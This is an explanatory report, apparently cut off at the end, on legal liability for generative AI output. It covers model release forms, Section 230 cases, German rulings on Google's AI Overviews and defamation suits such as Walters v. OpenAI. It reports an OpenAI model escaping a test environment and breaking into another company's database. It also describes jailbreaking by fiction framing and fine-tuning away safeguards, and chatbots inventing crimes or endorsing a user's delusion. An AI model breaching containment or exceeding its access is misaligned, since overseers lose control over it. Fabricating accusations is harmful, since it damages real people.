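# Platform liability for generative AI outputs and the governance of model release

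## Who builds, offers and uses a generative model

A generative model is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction, or prompt. ChatGPT and the image generators inside some social networks run on such models. Their output sometimes hurts people. A chatbot can accuse a real person of an invented crime or encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, and an image generator can make a sexual picture of a woman who never posed for one. Platform liability is the question of when the company behind such a service has to pay for the harm.

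When a company releases a model, it decides who may use it, from only its own staff to anyone with an internet connection. Governments increasingly want to influence this choice. It affects liability because it determines how much the company can still see and correct once people are using the model.

### From training to harm

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan discusses a hypothetical man who believes, without any basis, that his mother is plotting to kill him. The man tells a chatbot, the chatbot agrees with him, and he kills her. A December 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI in California makes similar allegations. Several parties other than the victim helped produce the chatbot's answer.

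The first party is the developer, the company or group that trains the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The model processes billions or trillions of examples while a learning algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Nobody writes the model's answers in advance, which Ramakrishnan contrasts with the many conscious choices programmers make in traditional software; a trained model is largely opaque even to the people who made it.

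At this point the model can only predict how a text is likely to continue. In a second stage, the developer shows it examples of good answers, rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. Much of the model's behaviour toward users, including its refusals, comes from this stage. This is also a good time to prevent the answer in the example. The developer can test how often the model endorses delusions, then fine-tune it (train it further on selected material) until it does so less often.

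The deployer then offers the model to users inside a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, the system around it, which includes a chat window, web access and content filters. A deployer can write standing instructions for the model, check users' ages and watch for signs that a user is in crisis. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. In other cases, a shop may run a customer-service bot on another company's model, and a third company may own the servers. The OECD's *AI openness*, using data from spring 2025, lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that both developed and hosted models, while Perplexity and Deep Infra only hosted other developers' models.

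The user supplies the prompt and decides what to do with the output. In the example, the man already had the delusion before he used the model. Other users deliberately work around a model's safeguards (the measures that stop or limit harmful outputs), for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or as an authorised test.

A platform is an online service that carries content to the public. No platform was involved in the mother's death, because the conversation stayed private. With a fake nude, much of the damage begins when a platform spreads the picture. A social network with its own image generator is both a deployer and a platform.

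The last party is the person harmed, who in the suicide cases is the user. The mother, however, never opened the app, agreed to its terms of service or saw a warning, so any claim on her behalf depends on what a company owes to strangers.

### Forms of release

The usual classification of release options comes from Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, examined systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and ordered the options from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Greater openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system but harder for its developer to control the risks.

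Five forms of release are enough for questions of liability. A staged release is a timetable for moving from one form to another. A chat window and an API can share a row because both keep the weights on a company's servers. Access for chosen organisations has its own row because the developer picks the users.

| Form of release | Who can monitor use | Who can change safeguards | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
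|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Access for chosen organisations | The developer, if the model stays on its servers | The developer, on the same condition | Yes on its own servers; doubtful once it has handed over a copy |
| Hosted access for the public | The developer or deployer | The developer; the deployer for its own product | Yes, for everyone or for one user |
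| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy | No |
| Weights with data and code | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy, who can also retrain from the start | No |

Developers use their most powerful models internally for their own research, and a model that can act on a computer can reach outsiders without being released. Ramakrishnan cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database.

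One reason developers give chosen organisations early access is to let the operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Early access is fairly secure while the model stays on the developer's servers, but once the developer shares the weights, security depends on the discretion of everyone who holds them. Solaiman notes that researchers share files within their circles, and that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer opened hosted access.

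Hosted access gives a company the most ways to intervene once the public is using a model. The company can check queries for suspicious patterns, suspend an account, send a user in distress to a crisis service, or correct the model for everybody at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through an API. This can weaken safeguards too, but the customised copy stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can shut it off. None of these measures works perfectly, and Ramakrishnan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested.

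When a model's weights can be downloaded, those powers pass to whoever holds a copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explain that the developer can no longer observe use or trace an abuse to its source. Output filters offer little help because anyone running the model can trivially disable them, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves them out of its list of distinctive safeguards for that reason. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them, even by accident when someone adapts the model with harmless data. One person's altered copy can also spread to many others.

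A developer cannot fully withdraw an open model once others have downloaded copies. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can take the model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers. Determined ones will look for a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a fix onto existing copies, because each holder decides whether to install it. Opening a model is therefore irreversible, while a company that keeps its model closed can still open it later.

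Most models called "open source" are open-weight models, meaning that the developer publishes the weights but not the training data and code. Publishing those as well lets outsiders examine what went into the model, including any private or illegal material, and rebuild it in a different form. But the developer already gives up most of its control by publishing the weights. The OECD counted more than half of the foundation models (large, general-purpose models) on the market in 2025 as open-weight.

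Solaiman's gradient describes only what a developer makes available. In a revision, *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate release from access, meaning whether people can in practice use what is available. They consider resources (chips, electricity, money), technical usability, and utility, which includes the languages a model handles well. They estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at home took at least eight processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. A small model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, also open-weight, ran on a personal computer. A closed model with a friendly interface can reach hundreds of millions of people who have never written code, and simple apps built on image generators have enabled schoolchildren to make sexual deepfakes.

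The revision also corrects one part of the table's fourth row. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor and block its users much as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. Who could have stopped a harmful output from an open-weight model therefore depends on whose computers were running it.

### The legal terms

Tort is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and recover money. In the United States, state judges have made most of tort law, and legislatures can change it. Its default rule is negligence, which has four elements.

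The first is duty. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. So the fact that the mother never used the chatbot does not bar her family's claim. The duty is broad for injury to people and property and much narrower for purely financial or emotional loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. Under existing negligence doctrine, the customer cannot recover the loss from the developer.

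Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Courts ask what precautions a reasonably prudent person would have taken. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, they weigh the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. Ignoring safety practices that the rest of the industry follows counts heavily against a defendant.

Causation, the link between the breach and the injury, is likely to be hard to prove in AI cases. The son might have killed his mother anyway. Even if he would not have, his own act came between the company's conduct and her death. Courts tend to treat another person's wrongdoing as breaking the link if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a flexible idea that states may apply quite differently. The fourth element, damage, is the loss itself.

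Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The classic cases are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area. Courts hesitate to add to these abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its hands, which is relevant to developers that publish model weights. Product liability law combines strict rules with rules closer to negligence, and it is unsettled whether a model is a product. Ramakrishnan argues that, for now, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

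Immunity defeats a claim even if the plaintiff could prove every element. The most important immunity here is Section 230, the 1996 US provision that protects online services from liability for content someone else provided.

Defendants usually raise such points early, in a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case before anyone has gathered evidence. In federal court, the judge assumes for this ruling that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, even if they are doubtful. *What Is the Difference Between a Conclusion and a Fact* explains that this assumption does not extend to legal conclusions. For example, a judge would accept the allegation that "the company cut short its safety tests" but not that "the company was negligent." Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the assumed facts must make the claim plausible, a standard that requires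 more than a bare possibility but less than a probability.

A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss has shown that the law may offer a remedy if the allegations are true. No court has yet found that the chatbot said the alleged words, that the company was careless or that anyone died as a result. The plaintiff gains discovery, the right to demand documents and testimony from the other side. In AI cases, the company holds much of the evidence about testing and known risks. Many cases go no further. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, and by January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle, so no jury weighed the evidence. A dismissal doesn't establish the facts either. It means that the claim fails as pleaded, and judges often let the plaintiff amend it.

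### The same answer from two machines

Suppose the son read his chatbot's answer on a company's website. Because every message passed through the company's servers, the company could have flagged or ended the conversation, directed him to help or closed his account. After the killing, it could retrain the model for all its users. The mother's family knows whom to sue. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, they can request the chat records and evidence of what the company knew about delusional users. Each precaution the company skipped is a possible breach.

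Now suppose a developer published the weights of the same model with its safeguards in place. A stranger removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and posted the altered copy under a false name. The son downloaded it, ran it on his own computer and read the same words. No company saw the conversation, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved. A negligence claim against the developer would have to challenge its decisions before publication: how it tested the model, how hard it made the safeguards to remove, and whether it should have released the weights at all. The claim would also have to show that the developer was responsible despite the later acts of the stranger and the son. The stranger is closer to the harm but may be impossible to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that it is unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open-weight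 model for harmful purposes.

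## Whether generated output counts as the company's own content

The company that hosted the chatbot could answer the family's lawsuit by arguing that the words were not its own. In the United States, Section 230 can end a case early on this ground, but only if the content came from someone else. Courts have not settled whether a generated answer counts as someone else's content. In August 2026, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still treated this as a new question that courts would soon have to face.

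### How the defence works

Before Section 230, a service that removed some offensive posts could become liable for the ones it missed, so the safest policy was to remove nothing. Congress wanted to end this incentive, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Under Section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because partial responsibility is enough, one post can have two content providers, and a service that is one of them cannot use this defence for that post.

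A company that relies on the defence has to establish three things. First, it must provide or use an interactive computer service, broadly one that gives many people access to a server. A hosted chatbot easily qualifies, but a developer that only publishes model weights has a weaker case. Second, the lawsuit must treat the company as a publisher or speaker. Courts identify the duty behind each claim, and the Ninth Circuit bars a claim if that duty would require the service to monitor third-party content. Third, the information must come from another provider, and most of the argument about generative AI concerns this element.

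The main test for whether generated output counts as the company's own content comes from a 2008 Ninth Circuit decision about Roommates.com, a website that matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. The site required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from menus, and it used the answers to filter listings. Fair-housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that the site had helped develop the discriminatory profiles because it demanded the answers and built its search around them. The site remained protected from liability for discriminatory remarks that subscribers wrote in an open comments box.

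Under the test, a service loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Helping to publish the content is not enough. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's post or shortens it is still protected, but one who deletes the "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" loses protection because that edit creates the libel. The court also protected neutral tools. A general search engine does not contribute to discrimination when someone types in "white roommate", since it works the same way for every query and the user supplied the unlawful part.

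### The argument against protection, and the replies

The case against protecting generated output has three premises. The first is that a company counts as the provider of information if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing it. The second is that a generative model creates information when it puts together a sentence that neither the user nor any source wrote. The third is that the company that trains or runs the model is at least partly responsible for that sentence. If all three are true, the output does not come from *another* provider and the defence fails.

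The first premise closely follows the statute's wording, though the Roommates.com test narrows it by requiring that the company's contribution be the unlawful part. Justice Neil Gorsuch seemed to accept the second in February 2023, at the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, that this goes beyond choosing or digesting existing content, and that it is not protected. But he was assuming this in order to ask about recommendations, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the statute, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. Cox argues that a protected service must not have helped create or develop the content. Judges may find this persuasive as a reading of the text, but the opinion of two legislators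 27 years after the vote does not bind them.

A company can dispute its responsibility for the output by pointing to the user, who supplies the prompt. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that generated content depends on user input and that the tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. On this view, a text generator is as neutral as a search engine. The argument is good when the prompt already contains the unlawful part, for example when a user asks for a fake news story accusing his neighbour of theft. It is much weaker when someone asks an innocent question, such as whether a shop is reliable, and receives an invented accusation of crime.

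One objection to the second premise is that a model only recombines what it learned from other people's writing, so every output has third-party origins. But every newspaper article also has third-party origins, and nobody thinks that a journalist's sources wrote the article. The statute concerns who provided the particular information, and if no text in the training data contains the accusation, it is hard to name another provider. The objection is stronger when a system retrieves a few web pages and condenses them, because readers can identify and check those pages.

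Summaries also resemble the snippets that search engines show under each link, and the statute gives this comparison some support. Its definition of covered services includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," as well as software that reorganises or translates it, a list Gorsuch was echoing. A summary is plainly a kind of digest, but the definition only identifies which businesses may use the defence. They must still show that the information came from someone else. They can do this when a summary keeps to its sources, but not easily when it adds a falsehood, because the sources do not contain the unlawful part.

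The argument that Section 230 does not protect generated output seems right about false statements that a model adds, but too broad if it means that no new sentence is protected.

### Two rulings on one day

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled on two lawsuits against Meta involving pump-and-dump schemes, in which scammers persuade people to buy an obscure stock, then sell their own shares once the price rises. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports that the investors suing in *Bouck v. Meta* say they lost more than $300 million. One ad appeared to show a Bank of America strategist promoting a free trading group with daily returns of 30 to 40%.

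*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, describes the three advertising tools at issue. One selects the images, layout and placement likely to perform best. Another mixes the advertiser's own pictures and phrases into new combinations. The third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write text and make images. A Reuters journalist had tested it by requesting an ad that asked people if they were interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced ads with that line and new ones that asked whether readers were tired of living from paycheck to paycheck and promised steady income from "our proven system."

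Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect this degree of participation. Meta created the new language, even if the scammers may have inspired it. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so nobody had yet proved that the scammers used the tools to make variations of the strategist's ad. The Reuters test is less decisive than it looks because the journalist's prompt already contained the most implausible promise, and some of the tool's additions were ordinary sales talk. The claim about a proven system is better evidence because it is a new false statement that could help persuade a victim.

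In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses scammers had used in fake endorsements argued that Meta's algorithms amplified the ads. Seeborg dismissed the case under Section 230 because the scammers alone had decided to use the likenesses and fake the endorsements, and Meta's tools for distributing ads were neutral. The result differed from *Bouck* because the *Bouck* plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software helped write the fraudulent ads, while the *Suddeth* plaintiffs alleged only that it spread them. Seeborg let the *Suddeth* plaintiffs amend their complaint, and the law firm Finnegan suggests that they could use *Bouck* as a guide.

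*Bouck* relied on *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), in which the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest sued over scam ads that used his image. In *Forrest*, another judge of the same court found that Meta might lose protection merely by optimising an ad's appearance to attract attention, and left the matter for later fact-finding. *Forrest* is harder to reconcile with *Roommates.com* than *Bouck* is, because a better layout can help a fraud succeed without adding to what makes it fraudulent.

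Baran and colleagues object that Seeborg went further than he needed to, since he could have found that Meta materially contributed to the ads without calling any of the language Meta's own creation. They think the difference matters once the defence is gone. A plaintiff who accuses a company of helping with someone else's false advertising must show that the company knew about the false advertising, but a company that makes the false advertisement itself can be liable under federal law without any intent to deceive. They fear that merely supplying the tool could then be enough for liability.

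Knowledge was already an issue in *Bouck* because one claim was that Meta had aided and abetted fraud. Meta replied that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this "confounding," because Meta had chosen to use software, and he thought the ads were ridiculous enough for a jury to infer that Meta knew about the fraud. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes him for never explaining when a machine's processing amounts to its owner's knowledge. The criticism seems fair, because a generative tool processes every word of every prompt, and under a loose standard its owner could be treated as knowing everything its users do with it.

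On 11 June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which blocks many class actions that use state law to sue over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. The theory that had defeated Section 230 now worked against the plaintiffs, because if Meta had helped write false ads that led them to buy the stock, theirs was in substance a securities case. Had the false statements not mattered to the purchase, the claims would have failed anyway. In July another judge of the court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. The dismissals do not undo the March reasoning about Section 230, which other judges may follow, though a trial court's ruling does not bind them. Someone suing over a false accusation or a death would also not face the securities problem.

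### Selecting content and writing it

*Suddeth* might have ended differently in Philadelphia. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court there considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok had not made the video, but its algorithm had chosen it for her. The court held that this choice was TikTok's own expression and fell outside Section 230. If selecting a video is enough, writing an answer should be more than enough. (Calling an output the company's own speech could also bring it constitutional protection.)

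Other appeals courts have disagreed about recommendations. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the appeals court in New York protected algorithms that suggested content from Hamas, and the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of group recommendations in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). These decisions help AI companies only a little, because in both cases someone else had written the content. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), according to Crowell & Moring, a California federal judge held that a platform does not lose protection just by using generative AI to moderate posts.

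The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 10 August 2026 concerns when a company can appeal. Meta faced thousands of lawsuits alleging that its social networks addict and harm young people, and it appealed as soon as the trial judge refused to dismiss many of the claims. A party normally has to wait for a final judgment, but there is an exception for immunity from suit, the right not to stand trial. The court held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability. The judges reasoned that Congress grants immunity from suit explicitly when it wants to, as it has in other statutes. They also noted that applying Section 230 requires examining the facts of each claim. The appeals court in Denver had reached the same result in 2016.

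Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) objects that the court discounted its own earlier decisions, several of which had used the phrase "immunity from suit." The court's opinion had already explained that none of those decisions considered whether companies could appeal immediately. Companies can still win a motion to dismiss, as Meta did in *Suddeth*. But if a trial judge wrongly rejects the defence, the company may have to go through discovery and a trial before an appeals court corrects the mistake, unless the judge permits an early appeal. In cases about generated output, discovery can reveal logs of what the user typed and what the model added.

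### Google's AI Overviews in Germany

German judges have gone further on whether a generated summary counts as the company's own words. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of a Munich publishing business, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam." The resulting overview began with "yes," described the business as known for dubious practices, listed features of the supposed fraud and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. It had confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

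The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the text had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google alone had influence over the AI and its algorithms. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a self-contained false headline even if the article inside is accurate. The court added that Google's argument would leave the feature with little use.

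Germany's highest civil court had been more lenient with ordinary search results, because nobody can use the internet without search engines and a search engine cannot investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges found neither reason convincing for AI Overviews, because people can search without them and Google can compare a summary with its source pages without contacting their authors. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusation, so the judges also worried that it might have nobody to sue if Google was not liable.

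The court found that Google had not acted merely as a host, so Google could not rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The exemption protects a service that stores information at a user's request, as long as the service does not know that the material is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Section 230 has no such condition, so a US service can keep its protection after a complaint. Both rules, however, cover only material from someone else. The EU exemption also allows injunctions, so even a protected host can be ordered to stop. The court considered whether Google's duty to check should begin only after a complaint, but the publisher had complained in February and Google had not made the comparison.

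The ruling is preliminary. It orders Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and awards no damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google said it would appeal. No appeal court appears to have published a decision by early December.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin sided with Google. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews named its brands while directing users to cheaper imitations. According to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, the judges found that Google had no "decisive influence" over the answers and that an average user would see them as a collection of information from other sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes two markedly different views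 of search engines and favors Berlin's, partly because liability for every summary could push companies to suppress too much.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings are compatible, and this seems the better reading. The Berlin court was deciding a trademark question, whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication. The Berlin summaries also largely matched the search results below them, and each statement had a supporting link. In the Munich case, none of the sources contained the central falsehood.

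### Bills in Congress

Congress could make much of the American dispute irrelevant. Senator Josh Hawley's office says in *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023) that his No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would make clear that companies cannot use Section 230 to defeat claims "related to generative AI." A plaintiff would no longer have to show that the company contributed to the unlawful part of an output, but would still have to prove the underlying wrong, such as defamation or negligence.

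Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 13 December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* said the bill was so badly drafted that it would disrupt the whole internet. The bill's choice of category is a problem because "related to generative AI" could cover a platform whose AI had only translated a user's libellous post or corrected its grammar, even though the user wrote everything unlawful in it.

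The more recent bills would abolish Section 230 for AI and everything else. Senator Lindsey Graham and nine colleagues from both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) in December 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Repeal would take effect two years after enactment, according to *Sunset Section 230 Act*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, which opposes the bill. A House bill from Harriet Hageman would end the protection after 31 December 2026, but LegisLetter's *H.R. 6746* (2026) still listed it in committee in April. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Senator Marsha Blackburn also proposed repeal after a two-year transition, in a discussion draft on AI released in March 2026.

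### Five outputs

The material contribution test is easier to judge with examples. Suppose a customer falsely claims on a review site that Alder Roofing, an imaginary company, took his deposit and never did the work. Someone then asks a chatbot with web access about the company.

If the chatbot quotes the review word for word and attributes it, the false information came from the customer. Section 230 should protect the chatbot's operator, even though a newspaper that printed the same quotation could be liable for repeating it. In Germany, the natural comparison would be the lenient rule for search results, under which the operator would have to act only once it learnt of an obvious violation. A quotation that the model has garbled or made up is different, because the customer never wrote it.

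A fair summary might read, "One reviewer says Alder kept his deposit and did no work." The words are new, but they add nothing to what was unlawful about the review. Under Roommates.com, this is like shortening a post, and the Berlin reasoning supports the same conclusion. Goldman's blog raises a broader reading of *Bouck*, under which any newly generated text loses protection. That reading is wrong because new wording does not by itself contribute to the illegality. The operator's protection does depend on the summary being fair, however. "Alder keeps its customers' deposits" omits the reviewer and turns one complaint into a claim about a general practice, which is close to deleting the "not" from a denial.

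Now suppose the chatbot finds a true report that the owner of another firm, Alder Roofing Supplies, went to prison for fraud, and it writes that the owner of Alder Roofing went to prison. Every source is accurate, and the falsehood comes entirely from the chatbot combining them. This is essentially the Munich case, and the operator would also have trouble under Section 230 naming another provider of the false statement. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, makes a comparable complaint in its lawsuit against Google.

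When an AI tool rewrites an ad, whether its operator keeps its protection depends on what the tool changes. If Alder's owner drafts an ad that falsely promises a lifetime guarantee and the tool only corrects the grammar, the false claim is still the owner's. If the tool adds that Alder holds a safety certificate it never received, the operator has contributed something unlawful. An intermediate case is an ad in which the tool invents no new fact but makes the false guarantee much more persuasive. *Forrest* suggests that this might be enough for the operator to lose protection, while the neutral-tools argument suggests that it is not. A judge would probably want to compare the draft, the prompt and the output, so the question may survive a motion to dismiss.

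In the last example, a user asks who owns Alder and the chatbot replies that the owner once stole from a charity. No source contains the accusation, and the user did not ask for an accusation. Of the five outputs, this is the hardest to describe as someone else's information. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges something similar in his suit against Google. The operator has a stronger argument if the user asked for a story in which the owner robs a charity, because the accusation then comes from the user. But the model would still supply the date, the amount and the police officer's quotation, and a judge who followed *Bouck* could hold the operator responsible for those.

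## False statements about real people

Even if a company loses the Section 230 defence, the owner of Alder Roofing, whom the chatbot accused of stealing from a charity, would still have to prove defamation. The details vary by state, but an American plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false factual statement about him, communicated it to at least one other person, was at fault in doing so, and caused him harm. Judges developed these rules for speakers who choose their own words, but nobody at the company writes a chatbot's answers, and usually nobody there has read them.

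Such lawsuits are still rare. In June 2026 the law professor Eugene Volokh's post *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), on The Volokh Conspiracy, counted the eighth and ninth in US courts.

### Applying the elements to a chatbot

Falsity is easy to show when a model invents a crime, but other errors start from something true. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh describes the case of Jeffery Battle, who sued Microsoft after Bing combined information about him with information about Jeffrey Battle, a different man with a terrorism-related conviction. Ordinary search results might have shown two people whose names were spelled differently, but Bing's summary put both into one paragraph. The two suits from June 2026 concern summaries that allegedly overstated the accusations in real documents, which is also a common complaint against newspapers.

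A defamatory statement must also be one that a reasonable reader would take as fact. Because this element depends on the reader's understanding, the lack of a human author matters less here than it does for fault. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports that OpenAI has argued ChatGPT is a tool and not a publisher, but that argument has less bearing on this element.

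In defamation law, publication only means that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement. This is easy to prove for a newspaper, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. A plaintiff who typed the question himself has shown only that he received the falsehood. To prove publication, he needs evidence from another recipient, or the company's logs, which he can normally get only in discovery.

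Harm can be lost business, lost standing in the community or emotional distress. Some states, including Delaware, also recognise defamation per se, under which a plaintiff does not have to prove that certain especially damaging accusations caused financial loss.

### Whose state of mind counts

The required degree of fault depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person usually has to prove only that the publisher was negligent about the facts. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not require spite. The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

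To find actual malice in an organisation, courts look at what the people responsible for the publication knew, such as the reporter and editor at a newspaper. There may be no such person for a chatbot's answer, so one could argue that actual malice is impossible because no one can mean a statement that a model generated. This argument is strong the first time an unexpected falsehood appears but weaker afterwards, because actual malice depends on what people knew, not on whether they composed the sentence. It also doesn't answer a claim of negligence.

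In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), Volokh writes that the state of mind that matters is the company's, not the AI's, and suggests that a company can acquire the necessary knowledge when someone tells it about the falsehood. If its staff learn that the chatbot is calling a man a thief, confirm that he isn't one and do nothing, they already know the claim is false when the chatbot repeats it, which they did not know the first time.

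A plaintiff can also argue that the company designed its system carelessly. He would need to identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken, such as checking accusations of crime against a source, but would not need to show that any employee knew about the false statement. This argument mainly helps private plaintiffs, because carelessness alone does not amount to actual malice.

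### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first American ruling on these questions after discovery came from a Georgia court in May 2025. Fred Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a syndicated radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of fraud or embezzlement.

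Riehl was better placed than most users to recognize that the accusation was false. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and had seen its warnings. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Judge Tracie Cason first issued a one-page order refusing to dismiss the case. After discovery, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She had three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

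One ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader with Riehl's experience and the warnings he was shown would not have taken it as fact without checking, and Riehl himself did not believe it.

Cason also found that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, because OpenAI knew it would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that this would impose strict liability for every error. She also found that Walters was a public figure, since he claimed 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment of his show, and that he had not shown actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut the testimony.

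The last reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that he could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction first and he never did.

Goldman says the case is too weak to offer more than limited lessons. The ruling on negligence is probably the most useful part for later cases. Cason was right that knowing about occasional errors cannot be negligence in itself, since every newspaper knows it will sometimes make mistakes. But a newspaper is expected to check a serious accusation before printing it, and Walters never showed what the equivalent check would be for a chatbot, though a plaintiff with a good expert might. Goldman also points out that judging OpenAI by industry practice is a problem because OpenAI is large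 enough to set much of that practice itself.

### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*

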